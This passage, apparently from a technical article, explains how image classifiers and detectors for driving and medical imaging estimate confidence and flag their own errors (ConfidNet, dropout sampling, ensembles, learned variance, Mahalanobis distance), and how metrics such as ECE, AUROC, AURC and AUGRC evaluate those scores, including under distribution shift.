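In the example, K is 3 and the TCP of 0.30 is less than 1/3, which is enough to show that "sky" is wrong. A TCP between 1/3 and 1/2 is inconclusive. At a TCP of 0.40, the network misclassifies the trailer if sky has 0.45 and sign 0.15, but classifies it correctly if sky has 0.35 and sign 0.25. This range widens as the number of classes grows, and for 100 classes it runs from 0.01 to 0.5. Corbière and colleagues found that few predictions fell in the inconclusive range, at least for their CIFAR-10 classifier.

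They also defined a version with no inconclusive range, the ratio of TCP to MCP. It is 1 for every correct prediction and less than 1 for every error. In the trailer example it is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5.

Nobody can compute either quantity at run time, because both require the correct answer. A system has to estimate the TCP from the image, and the guarantees don't apply to the estimate. The TCP is also undefined for an object outside the list of classes, such as the rickshaw in Corbière's driving example, because none of the network's outputs represents the correct class.

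### ConfidNet

Corbière and colleagues train a small network, ConfidNet, to estimate the TCP. ConfidNet takes as input the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer. These features hold more information about the image than the class probabilities do, so ConfidNet can in principle distinguish two images with identical probabilities.

Training has three steps:

1. Train the classifier as usual and then freeze it, so that its predictions no longer change.
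2. Run the training images through it. The correct labels are known for these images, so each one has a TCP. Train ConfidNet's five layers to reproduce that number, using the average squared difference as the loss.
3. Make a copy of the classifier's feature-extracting layers and adjust the copy together with ConfidNet. The original layers continue to produce the classifications.

At run time, a version without the third step adds only five small layers. The full version needs a second set of feature-extracting layers, so it requires close to as much computation as running two networks. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, a 2020 follow-up, found that making ConfidNet deeper did not improve its estimates.

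Corbière and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small photographs in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and road scenes in which the network labels every pixel (CamVid). They compared it with the MCP and with two methods explained below, dropout sampling and the distance-based Trust Score. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve for errors. It is 100% if every wrong prediction ranks as more suspicious than every correct one. A random ranking scores about the same as the classifier's error rate, so results can be compared only within a row.

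| Dataset and network | MCP | Dropout | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.7% | 38.2% | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 35.1% | 38.5% | 35.9% | 45.9% |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 48.2% | 43.9% | 43.3% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 45.4% | 46.4% | 38.1% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.0% | 72.6% | 66.8% | 73.7% |
| CamVid, SegNet | 48.5% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 50.5% |

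ConfidNet came first in every comparison, but its lead over the MCP was large only on the easy digits. On the road scenes, at a threshold that accepted 95% of the correctly labelled pixels, ConfidNet accepted 61.5% of the mislabelled ones, against 63.9% for the MCP.

ConfidNet has few errors to learn from. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on about 96% of its training images but only 66% of held-out images, so ConfidNet trained on far fewer errors than the classifier would make in use. Training ConfidNet on held-out images instead barely helped on CIFAR-100 and gave much worse results on MNIST, where the held-out set was small and the classifier was almost always right. The shortage of errors may also explain why the TCP worked better as a target than a plain label of right or wrong, which scored two points lower on CIFAR-10, at 48.0%. Unlike the plain label, a TCP of 0.55 shows that a correct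 prediction was a narrow one.

Corbière's thesis repeated the image-classification experiments over five training runs. ConfidNet's lead over the MCP on CIFAR-10 grew to more than five points, at 53.7% against 48.4%. ConfidNet also beat the MCP of two averaged networks, a fair comparison because both methods need about the same amount of computation to run. But the thesis also measured the average error rate as the system withdraws its least confident predictions. By that measure, dropout sampling did better than ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, with 10.1% against 10.8%.

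In one of the failures the thesis includes, the classifier labels a 3 in a house number as a 9, with an MCP of 0.93. ConfidNet estimates a TCP of 0.74, which is lower but still well above 1/2. A real TCP above 1/2 would guarantee a correct prediction.

Jaeger and colleagues tested ConfidNet on harder data, using the same average error rate, and got mixed results. On medical images from the CAMELYON dataset, ConfidNet's rate was half the MCP's, at 0.5% compared with 1.0%. On wildlife photographs it was more than double, at 14.3% compared with 6.2%. On the two CIFAR datasets, the MCP averaged over dropout samples did slightly better than ConfidNet, because the averaging made the classifier itself more accurate and so left fewer errors to detect.

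### Dropout sampling and ensembles

Engineers can estimate a network's confidence by comparing several of its predictions for the same image, instead of training a second network to judge it. If small changes to the network's weights change its answer, the training data probably didn't determine the answer. The spread of the predictions therefore measures epistemic uncertainty, and the method is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs.

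Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Normally all the units are on when the network is in use. In dropout sampling, also called Monte Carlo dropout, the switching continues. The system runs the same image through the network T times, each time with different units off, and averages the results:

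P(Y = k | x) ≈ (1/T) × [P(Y = k | x, W_1) + … + P(Y = k | x, W_T)]

W_t stands for the weights that remain active in run t. Under certain assumptions, the average approximates a Bayesian calculation, which weights the predictions of all possible networks by how well each fits the training data. Corbière's thesis cites evidence that the approximation is poor and that the resulting uncertainty estimates are unreliable.

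The other drawback is that sampling is slow. Kendall and Gal ran their network 50 times per image. One run took 150 milliseconds for a 640 by 480 pixel image on a graphics processor of the time, and they report that sampling often made such a network 50 times slower. At that rate, each image takes 7.5 seconds, during which a car at 74 mph travels about 250 metres. Sampling takes much less time if only the last few layers use dropout, because the system can compute the earlier layers once and reuse the results.

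An ensemble is several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The system averages their predictions in the same way. Corbière describes ensembles as simple and better at representing uncertainty than the Bayesian approximations. Five networks take five times as much computation and memory to train, store and run as one, which is a burden on a car's computer.

The average alone doesn't distinguish the two types of uncertainty. It can be an even split because every network gives an even split, or because the networks confidently give different answers. A common way to separate these cases is to subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction:

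mutual information = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference, called mutual information, represents epistemic uncertainty. The following table shows an example with three networks and three classes, using natural logarithms.

| Predictions of the three networks | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
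|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) from all three | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |

The second row might come from an overexposed picture and the third from an unfamiliar object. (Corbière's thesis uses the same example but gives the last two values of mutual information the wrong way round.)

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that their experiments gave no clear way to tell the two types of uncertainty apart. They had expected mutual information to work best on unfamiliar classes and average entropy on familiar data. Average entropy did generally do better on familiar data, but mutual information had no matching advantage under distribution shift. On wildlife photographs with some classes held back from training, the average error rate was 17.5% with average entropy as the confidence score and 21.8% with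 mutual information.

Agreement between the networks is also weak evidence that they are right. An ensemble's members usually learn from the same images, so if those images show trucks only from behind, all the members may make the same mistake about a truck seen from the side. Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six datasets, mostly medical, and found that ensembles made the classifiers more accurate. After the researchers accounted for the higher accuracy, ensembles were not consistently better than the plain MCP at detecting the remaining errors.

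### Learning the variance

Dropout and ensembles are slow ways to deal with noise in the input, which a single network can learn to recognise. Kendall and Gal's network has two outputs for each pixel. For a task such as estimating depth, they are the predicted distance ŷ and a variance σ², which says how far off the prediction is likely to be. The training data contains only true distances, with no labels for uncertainty. The network learns the variance from the form of the loss, where D is the number of pixels and s_i = log σ_i²:

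L = (1/D) × Σ_i [ ½ exp(−s_i) (y_i − ŷ_i)² + ½ s_i ]

The first term divides the squared error by the variance, so a larger variance reduces the loss from a given error. The second term grows with the variance, which keeps the network from assigning a high variance to every pixel. If a prediction is 4 metres off, the loss for that pixel is 8.0 with a variance of 1, 1.9 with a variance of 16, and 2.4 with a variance of 100. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, here 16. The network has no access to its error on a particular pixel when it makes a prediction, so it learns to assign high variances to the kinds of pixel where its errors tend to be large.

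The loss also gives pixels with a high variance less weight in training, so noisy measurements and wrong labels affect the network less.

For classification, Kendall and Gal's network predicts each logit and the variance of a random error around it. The system draws many noisy versions of the logits, applies softmax to each and averages the results. It repeats only this last step of the calculation, so the method adds almost nothing to the run time.

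A learned variance covers only aleatoric uncertainty, so Kendall and Gal combined it with dropout sampling. With T runs, the total variance of a predicted distance is approximately

Var(y) ≈ [ average of ŷ_t² − (average of ŷ_t)² ] + average of σ_t²

The term in brackets is the spread between the runs, which represents epistemic uncertainty. The last term is the average learned variance. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that both terms only approximate the true quantities and that users need to check how accurate the approximations are.

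Kendall and Gal tested the method on labelling road scenes (CamVid), labelling indoor scenes (NYUv2) and estimating depth from single pictures (Make3D and NYUv2). It made the networks slightly more accurate. On CamVid, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 67.1% for the plain network, 67.4% with the learned variance, 67.2% with dropout sampling and 67.5% with both. For indoor scenes, the figures were 36.5%, 37.1%, 36.7% and 37.3%, in the same order. The depth results on Make3D were mixed. Combining the learned variance with dropout sampling cut the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149 but raised the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, from 3.92 to 4.08.

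The learned variance was high for distant objects, reflective surfaces and object outlines, where depth is hard to judge from one picture. The spread between dropout runs was high for things rare in the training data, such as people in the indoor NYUv2 pictures. In one road scene, the network failed to label a footpath, and only the epistemic uncertainty rose there.

They then varied the amount of training data and tested some of the networks on an unrelated dataset. The two measures use different scales, so numbers can be compared only within the same column and task.

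| Task | Training data | Test data | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Depth | Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| Depth | All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth | All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Labelling | A quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Labelling | Half of CamVid | CamVid | 0.156 | 1.66 |
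| Labelling | All of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Labelling | All of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

Epistemic uncertainty fell as the training data grew and rose on the unrelated images, as the theory predicts. Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data. Their depth results support this, but in the labelling task aleatoric uncertainty more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264.

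The depth figures also show why an alarm threshold doesn't transfer from one network to another. The network trained on all of Make3D had an epistemic uncertainty of 4.87 on unfamiliar indoor scenes, while the one trained on a quarter of the data had 7.73 on the familiar kind of picture. A threshold of 6 would, on average, have missed the first network's unfamiliar scenes and raised an alarm for the second network's familiar ones.

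Kendall and Gal found that the two measures gave very similar results when used to rank pixels by uncertainty, and suggested that a network with only one of them partly compensates for the lack of the other. So for ordinary errors on familiar data, the learned variance, which takes less computation, may do nearly as well as 50 dropout runs. Kendall and Gal still recommended epistemic uncertainty for safety-critical systems, which have to detect situations missing from the training data, but left a real-time version to future research.

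Evidential networks are an attempt to estimate epistemic uncertainty faster, in a single run, by also using the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. In the form that Corbière describes, the network treats exp(z_k) as the amount of evidence for class k. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same probabilities as logits of −8, −9 and −10, but the total evidence is 11.1 for the first set and 0.0005 for the second. A low total should mean that the training data contained few images like this one. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that, so evidential networks use a different loss.

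### Distance from the training data

A more direct test for unfamiliar input is to measure how far the image is from the training images. Distance-based methods usually compare features from one of the network's last layers rather than pixels, because two pictures of the same truck can differ in almost every pixel.

Trust Score, the method in the ConfidNet comparison, uses the ratio of two distances:

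Trust Score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

A high ratio means the image lies much closer to training examples of the predicted class than to those of any other class. The system has to store training examples and search them for every new image, which takes a lot of memory and time. Distances also become less informative when there are many features. On CamVid, where every training pixel is an example, Corbière and colleagues could use only a small sample of the pixels, which may have contributed to the method's poor result there.

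The Mahalanobis distance avoids the search by summarising the training data. For each class k, engineers compute the average feature vector μ_k, and for all classes together a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features usually vary. For an image with features f(x), the confidence score is

M(x) = max_k [ −(f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k) ]

The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class average, so a score near zero means the image is typical of some class. The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images hardly vary. The calculation needs one run of the network and a few matrix operations.

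The method is meant for objects from unknown classes and can miss confusions between known ones. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog, the image's features may lie so close to the average for dogs that the distance doesn't reveal the error. Jaeger and colleagues' results fit this. With some digits held back from training on SVHN, the Mahalanobis score had an average error rate of 12.4%, against 14.7% for the MCP. On CIFAR-100, with unfamiliar varieties of known classes, its rate was 15.8%, against 7.0% for the MCP.

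They found a similar pattern for an even simpler score, the largest logit before softmax. It often did better than the MCP on images from entirely different datasets but worse on ordinary errors. None of the methods they tested beat the MCP, or its average over dropout samples, across the whole range of failures.

### From images to pixels and boxes

These methods extend easily to semantic segmentation, where every pixel has its own score. A CamVid image of 480 by 360 pixels therefore has 172,800 scores. ConfidNet needs only a change of layer type to produce a confidence map instead of one number.

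Almost every road scene contains some uncertain pixels. Kendall and Gal found high aleatoric uncertainty along the edges of objects and in the distance, where small errors are usually harmless. Before a car can act on a map of this uncertainty, its software has to distinguish a thin uncertain line around a parked car from an uncertain patch in the middle of the lane.

Confidence is harder to estimate in object detection because a detector predicts a position as well as a class. The class score of a box works much like an MCP, and a detector can learn a variance for each edge of a box, as Kendall and Gal's network does for depth. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) describes a method that uses both. It deletes each box whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Engineers can weight missed objects and false detections differently, or set a limit such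 as 1% for undetected objects. The method runs after the detector and requires no retraining if the detector already outputs an uncertainty for the class and for the position. But it can only delete boxes, so it cannot recover an object for which the detector drew no box.

A missed object has no confidence score to adjust, which also complicates research on the problem. *TIDE* (2020), a tool for analysing detectors' errors, estimates how much each kind of error lowers a detector's measured performance by correcting the error and measuring the improvement. To correct a missed object, the tool would have to add a box and invent a score for it, and the result would depend heavily on that score. TIDE therefore removes the missed object from the list of objects to find.

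Regions that a detector correctly leaves empty are hard to count. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) notes that a detector's output does not record what it treated as background. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) raises the question of how many non-objects an empty image contains. Without that number, researchers cannot calculate the share of empty places that a detector correctly left alone, but they can count false alarms per empty image.

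*A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) points out that, even for the boxes a detector does draw, the usual tests take no account of predicted uncertainty and count a box as correct if it overlaps the true one enough. A detector therefore scores no higher for giving its badly placed boxes a high variance.

*Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction* (2022) treats all the objects in an image as one random set, so the detector outputs a probability distribution over possible sets. In one version, each box has a probability that its object exists, and a further term spreads the expected number of other objects across the image. Testers can then score the detector by how probable the true set was under its distribution. A missed object lowers this score even though it has no box. At run time, the further term could give a planner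 an estimate of the chance that a region contains an unseen object, but only if the network has learned where it tends to miss objects.

A monitor can also look for traces of a miss inside the detector, such as the rejected proposals that Miller and colleagues studied.

### Models that output text or a driving path

Some newer models, called vision-language models, answer questions about an image in words instead of producing class labels or boxes. They choose each word, or part of a word, with a softmax over their vocabulary, so each step has an MCP. This MCP partly reflects uncertainty about wording. If a model gives "truck" 0.45 and "lorry" 0.45, its MCP is only 0.45, although the two words together give the same object a probability of 0.9. Comparing the meanings of several sampled answers avoids this problem, but the model has to generate each answer.

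An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into a path for the car. It has no list of classes, so the MCP and TCP don't apply unless the model chooses from a fixed set of paths. A learned variance or the spread of an ensemble can be used instead, but a large spread doesn't always mean a mistake. If half of the networks steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, both paths may be safe, even though their average would hit the obstacle. If every network misses the obstacle, the spread may be small.

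## How well confidence scores find errors

A confidence score can be good in three senses, which papers often treat as one. It can be calibrated, so that the network is right on about 80% of the images it scores at 0.80. It can rank errors below correct outputs, which failure detection needs. It can also separate unfamiliar inputs from images like those the network trained on.

A network that is right on 90% of its images and reports a confidence of 0.90 for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding errors because they are all the same. A poorly calibrated network can still have scores that separate errors from correct outputs. If it reported 0.99 for every correct output and 0.98 for every error, it would be very overconfident about its errors, but flagging every output that scored below 0.985 would catch all of them.

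Recognising unfamiliar inputs is a different problem from finding errors, because a network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears and receives a picture of a kind of ape that was not in its training data. The classifier may still correctly label it an ape. Tests of unfamiliar-input detection usually do not measure whether the label was right, so a method can score well by rejecting this picture and accepting one of a familiar kind of bear that the classifier has mislabelled as an ape.

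### Expected calibration error and temperature scaling

The usual measure of poor calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the test images into bins by confidence, such as 0.80 to 0.90, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its images that the network got right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

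Here n is the number of images, n_m the number in bin m, acc_m the accuracy in that bin and conf_m the average confidence in it. Suppose 1,000 images fall into two bins. The first has 600 images, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the second has 400, with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07.

The ECE depends on how the confidence scores are binned, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. For the network that reports 0.99 when it is right and 0.98 when it is wrong, the ECE is 0.089 if both values fall in one bin and 0.107 if they fall in separate bins.

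The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant T. Engineers choose the T that best fits the labels of held-out images. A T above 1 lowers the network's confidence but never changes the predicted class, because the largest logit stays the largest.

Temperature scaling can change the ranking of images by confidence only when there are three or more classes, and even then the changes matter little in practice. For example, an image with logits of 2, 0 and −10 has a maximum class probability (MCP) of 0.88, and one with logits of 3, 0 and 0 has an MCP of 0.91. At a temperature T of 2, the values become 0.73 and 0.69, so the two images swap places.

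### From a ranking to a warning

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic) measures how well confidence scores rank correct outputs above errors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting as half. The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct outputs flagged as the threshold changes. The network that always reports 0.90 has an AUROC of 0.5 because all its scores tie.

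A system in use needs a single threshold, and the results at that threshold depend on how common errors are. Suppose a network misreads 200 of 10,000 images, and a failure detector flags 90% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct outputs | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

The error rate among the accepted images is 0.23%, down from 2%. But only 180 of the 1,160 warnings, about 16%, are for real errors, because correct outputs outnumber errors by 49 to 1. If a better network misread only 20 images, the same detector would flag 18 errors and 998 correct outputs, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be for real errors. This percentage falls as the network improves, unless the detector improves too.

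The detector in this example is about as good as many published ones. If it outputs only "flagged" or "accepted", its AUROC is 0.90.

Another common measure is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. Engineers set the threshold to flag 95% of the errors, then measure the share of correct outputs it also flags. Papers usually call this FPR95, but in failure detection the abbreviation often means something else. Zhu and colleagues, for example, set the threshold to accept 95% of the correct outputs and report the share of errors it also accepts.

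With ResNet110, an ordinary network, the threshold missed 43% of the errors on CIFAR-10. The network was right on 94.3% of the images, so it would make 570 errors on 10,000 images. The threshold would catch about 323 of them and miss 247, and it would also flag about 470 correct answers as errors.

### Error rate and coverage

Coverage is the share of images the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those images. In the example with 200 errors, coverage is 88.4% and selective risk is 0.23%. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the ranking is good, also lowers selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

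The AURC reflects both how often the network is wrong and how well the confidence score ranks the errors, which is why Jaeger and colleagues recommended it. Some methods change the network itself, and a method that makes the network worse can still raise the AUROC if the added errors are easy to detect, whereas the AURC also includes the effect of making more errors.

Two years later, several of the same researchers showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) that the AURC gives far too much weight to the most confident errors. They propose using the generalized risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all images instead of only the accepted ones. In the example, it is 20/10,000, or 0.20%.

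A test with ten images and one error shows the difference. The system first accepts only the image it is most confident about, then the top two, and so on up to all ten. The table gives both kinds of risk, averaged over the ten steps.

| Position of the error, by confidence | Average selective risk | Average generalized risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.293 | 0.100 |
| 2nd | 0.193 | 0.090 |
| 9th | 0.021 | 0.020 |
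| 10th | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Moving the error from first to second place lowers the average selective risk by 0.100, but moving it from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011. The average generalized risk falls by 0.010 for each place the error moves down. The difference comes from steps at which the system accepts only one or two images, which is too few for the network to be useful in a car or clinic.

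For a large test set, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) depends only on the accuracy and the AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

A network with an accuracy of 0.98 and an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.0022, which means that about 0.2% of all images are undetected errors, averaged over all thresholds. This share would be 1% with random confidence scores and 0.02% with a perfect ranking.

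Traub and colleagues re-ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets with the new measure, the AUGRC, and the top three changed on five of them. On CIFAR-10, one method had higher accuracy than another and ranked its errors better by confidence, but had a worse AURC. The cause was a handful of very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. A small difference in AURC between two methods may therefore be due to a few such images. The AUGRC also averages over thresholds that a given system would never use, so Traub and colleagues suggest restricting it to the relevant range.

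### Methods that help with one aim and harm another

Zhu and colleagues tested whether four training methods known to improve calibration and six methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs also help to find errors. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each, and compared each method with the MCP of an ordinarily trained network. Only one of the 60 combinations of method, network and dataset raised the AUROC for errors, from 0.901 to 0.907. The negative effects also appeared on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

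Focal loss, a training method that gives less weight to easy images, produced the one success. Its effect on CIFAR-100 was more typical. With ResNet110 it cut the ECE from 15.0% to 5.7% but also lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.849 to 0.846. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards a target slightly below 1 for the correct class, lowered the AUROC much more, from 0.90 to 0.81 for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10.

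These training methods lower confidence across the board, on clear images as well as doubtful ones. That closes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, but it also removes information about which images were hard. Zhu and colleagues express this by splitting a network's expected loss into three parts:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Grouping loss arises when predictions with the same confidence have different true chances of being right. Irreducible loss comes from ambiguity in the images. The network that always reports 0.90 has no calibration loss, so grouping loss is the only loss it can still reduce. Label smoothing reduced the calibration loss and increased the grouping loss.

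Temperature scaling did less harm but still didn't help. When Zhu and colleagues chose the temperature using held-out images, the AUROC fell by between 0.002 and 0.018. Even when they chose it using the test images, which no real system could do, the AUROC rose by at most about 0.002.

The conflict appears in a single network design for the methods aimed at unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the AUROC for ResNet110 trained on CIFAR-10, first for finding the network's own errors and then for recognising images from six unrelated datasets. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of exp(z_k) over all classes. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the image, and LogitNorm limits the size of the logits during training.

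| Method | Own errors | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Energy score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Largest logit | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| ODIN | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| LogitNorm | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Finding errors and detecting unfamiliar images call for different rules. If pictures of vehicles are arranged along a line from cars to trucks, errors cluster in the middle, where the classes overlap and the maximum class probability (MCP) is low. Unfamiliar vehicles may also lie in the middle, but some, such as one longer than any truck in the training data, lie beyond the ends, where the MCP is very high. A score that measures how common an image is will be low beyond the ends, but it can be high in the middle if the training set contains many vehicles of that kind. It may also be low for an odd-looking truck that the network classifies correctly.

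Calibration and ranking can improve together. Zhu and colleagues' method trains the network so that small changes to its weights barely affect its loss, then averages weights from late in training. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for errors rose from 0.90 to 0.94 and the ECE fell from 3.8% to 0.5%. The AUROC for unfamiliar images also rose to 0.94. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC for errors rose less, from 0.85 to 0.87. However, the method requires retraining the network, which a carmaker that buys a finished one may be unable to do.

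The paper also reports that, late in ordinary training, the AUROC for errors starts to fall while accuracy is still rising. An engineer who keeps the most accurate version may therefore end up with one whose errors are harder to detect.

### Attempts to beat the maximum class probability

Until recently, separate groups of researchers studied misclassification, unfamiliar inputs, uncertainty and selective classification, each with its own tests. Jaeger and colleagues' results on the MCP come from FD-Shifts, a benchmark they built to compare methods from all of these fields on the same errors. Two papers from October 2026 tested newer networks and methods and also found the MCP hard to beat.

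Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared 20 scores on five networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they used 77 sets of images: 75 sets of damaged images (15 kinds of damage at five strengths), one of unusually difficult photographs, and one of drawings and other renditions. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the networks. CANARY is their own method.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
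|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |
| Trust Score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Energy score | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |

CANARY combines the MCP with a distance. To compute the distance, it removes from an image's features the directions that vary most across the training set, then measures how far the remainder lies from training images of the predicted class. The MCP gets 70% to 95% of the weight in the combined score. CANARY's AUROC was at least as high as the MCP's in 379 of the 385 tests and at most 0.0002 lower in the rest, but the average gain on these three networks was less than 0.01.

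The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.423 on ViT-B/16, which is worse than chance, although on ConvNeXt-B it was not far below the MCP. An engineer who chose it because of its results on one network could get misleading warnings on another.

Shin and Kim explain why so few scores add anything to the MCP. Measuring distance to the predicted class, rather than to the whole training set, improved their distance score by 5.6 percentage points when they used it alone. When they combined it with the MCP, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because the MCP already reflects how clearly an image belongs to one class. CANARY's gain comes from information the MCP doesn't capture, but CANARY still can't detect an error on an image that looks typical of the wrong class in every respect.

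The other paper, Kalita and Singh's *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), tested whether errors can be found by checking how stable a prediction is under small changes to the image. It applied six mild changes to each image, including a two-degree rotation and a little noise, and combined the stability of the label and of the confidence into one score. Across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, this score had an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the MCP, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

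Kalita and Singh prove that a small change to an image can flip the label only if the gap between the two largest logits is small compared with how far the change moves the logits. The original run already gives this gap. Testing whether the label survives small changes can therefore add information about errors only if the logits move by different amounts for correct and wrong predictions with the same gap. When they compared such predictions, the amount of movement separated correct from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

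Their results also show that errors are harder to find among confident predictions, which a system is most likely to accept without a check. About 600 images per run had an MCP of at least 0.90, and some 15 of those predictions were wrong. The gap between the two largest logits separated these silent failures from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.874 over all images. Label stability was no better than chance.

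One of the four datasets in this comparison was a set of small retinal scans with four diagnoses. The MCP's AUROC was 0.778 on the scans, compared with 0.883 to 0.950 on the three sets of ordinary photographs. The convolutional networks were right on only 62% to 65% of the scans, but kept the same label under more than 90% of the mild changes, a figure slightly inflated because the rotation had no effect on these scans. The stability of a diagnosis under mild changes to the image is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

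All these comparisons used image classifiers. The earlier results on mislabelled pixels and on objects missed by a lidar detector show that errors are no easier to find in driving scenes. Shin and Kim say they have not yet tested CANARY on pixel-by-pixel labelling or medical imaging.

### When the images change

Warnings matter most under distribution shift, because networks make more errors then. FD-Shifts shows how much worse the results become. The table gives the AURC of the MCP, as a percentage, for a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The transformer is a newer design and had already been trained on a large set of other photographs.

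| Training data and change | Convolutional, familiar | Convolutional, changed | Transformer, familiar | Transformer, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, damaged images | 0.6 | 9.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, damaged images | 7.0 | 28.9 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| BREEDS (photographs), new varieties | 0.8 | 17.5 | 0.2 | 10.5 |
| CAMELYON (tissue slides), new hospital | 1.0 | 14.3 | 0.01 | 6.3 |
| iWildCam (wildlife), new locations | 6.2 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 7.1 |

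The increase varies greatly between datasets. The transformer even did slightly better on wildlife photographs from new locations, but its AURC rose several hundredfold on tissue slides from another hospital. Good results on familiar images are therefore a poor guide to how a score will do on unfamiliar ones. Dropout sampling, for example, had the lowest AURC of all on the transformer's familiar tissue slides, but on slides from the new hospital its AURC was 30%, nearly five times that of the plain MCP.

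Part of the increase reflects lower accuracy, because the AURC also depends on accuracy, but the ranking gets worse too. Zhu and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog. The AUROC of the MCP fell from 0.90 to 0.80 for ResNet110, and by about as much for the other two networks. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct outputs, the share of errors accepted rose from 43% to 70% for ResNet110. Their training method reduced the 70% to 64%.

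The two effects multiply. On undamaged images, 247 of ResNet110's 570 errors would go undetected. If damage only doubled the number of errors, about 800 would go undetected, more than three times as many.

Even the 70% is optimistic, because it assumes that engineers have reset the threshold for the damaged images. That requires correct labels, which a car driving into fog doesn't have. With its old threshold, the car might flag far more than 5% of its correct outputs, or accept even more of its errors. Calibration has a similar problem, since engineers choose the T of temperature scaling using familiar images. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Ovadia and colleagues that found calibration methods generally perform worse under shift.

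A shift can also leave every image looking normal, so that no check of image quality would detect it. In Kalita and Singh's training set of retinal scans, 47% of the eyes were healthy and 8% had drusen, small deposits under the retina. The test set had the four diagnoses in equal numbers. A network trained on the first mixture is biased towards the common diagnoses. Correcting for the different proportions reduced the gap between the predictions' stability and their accuracy by about 40%.

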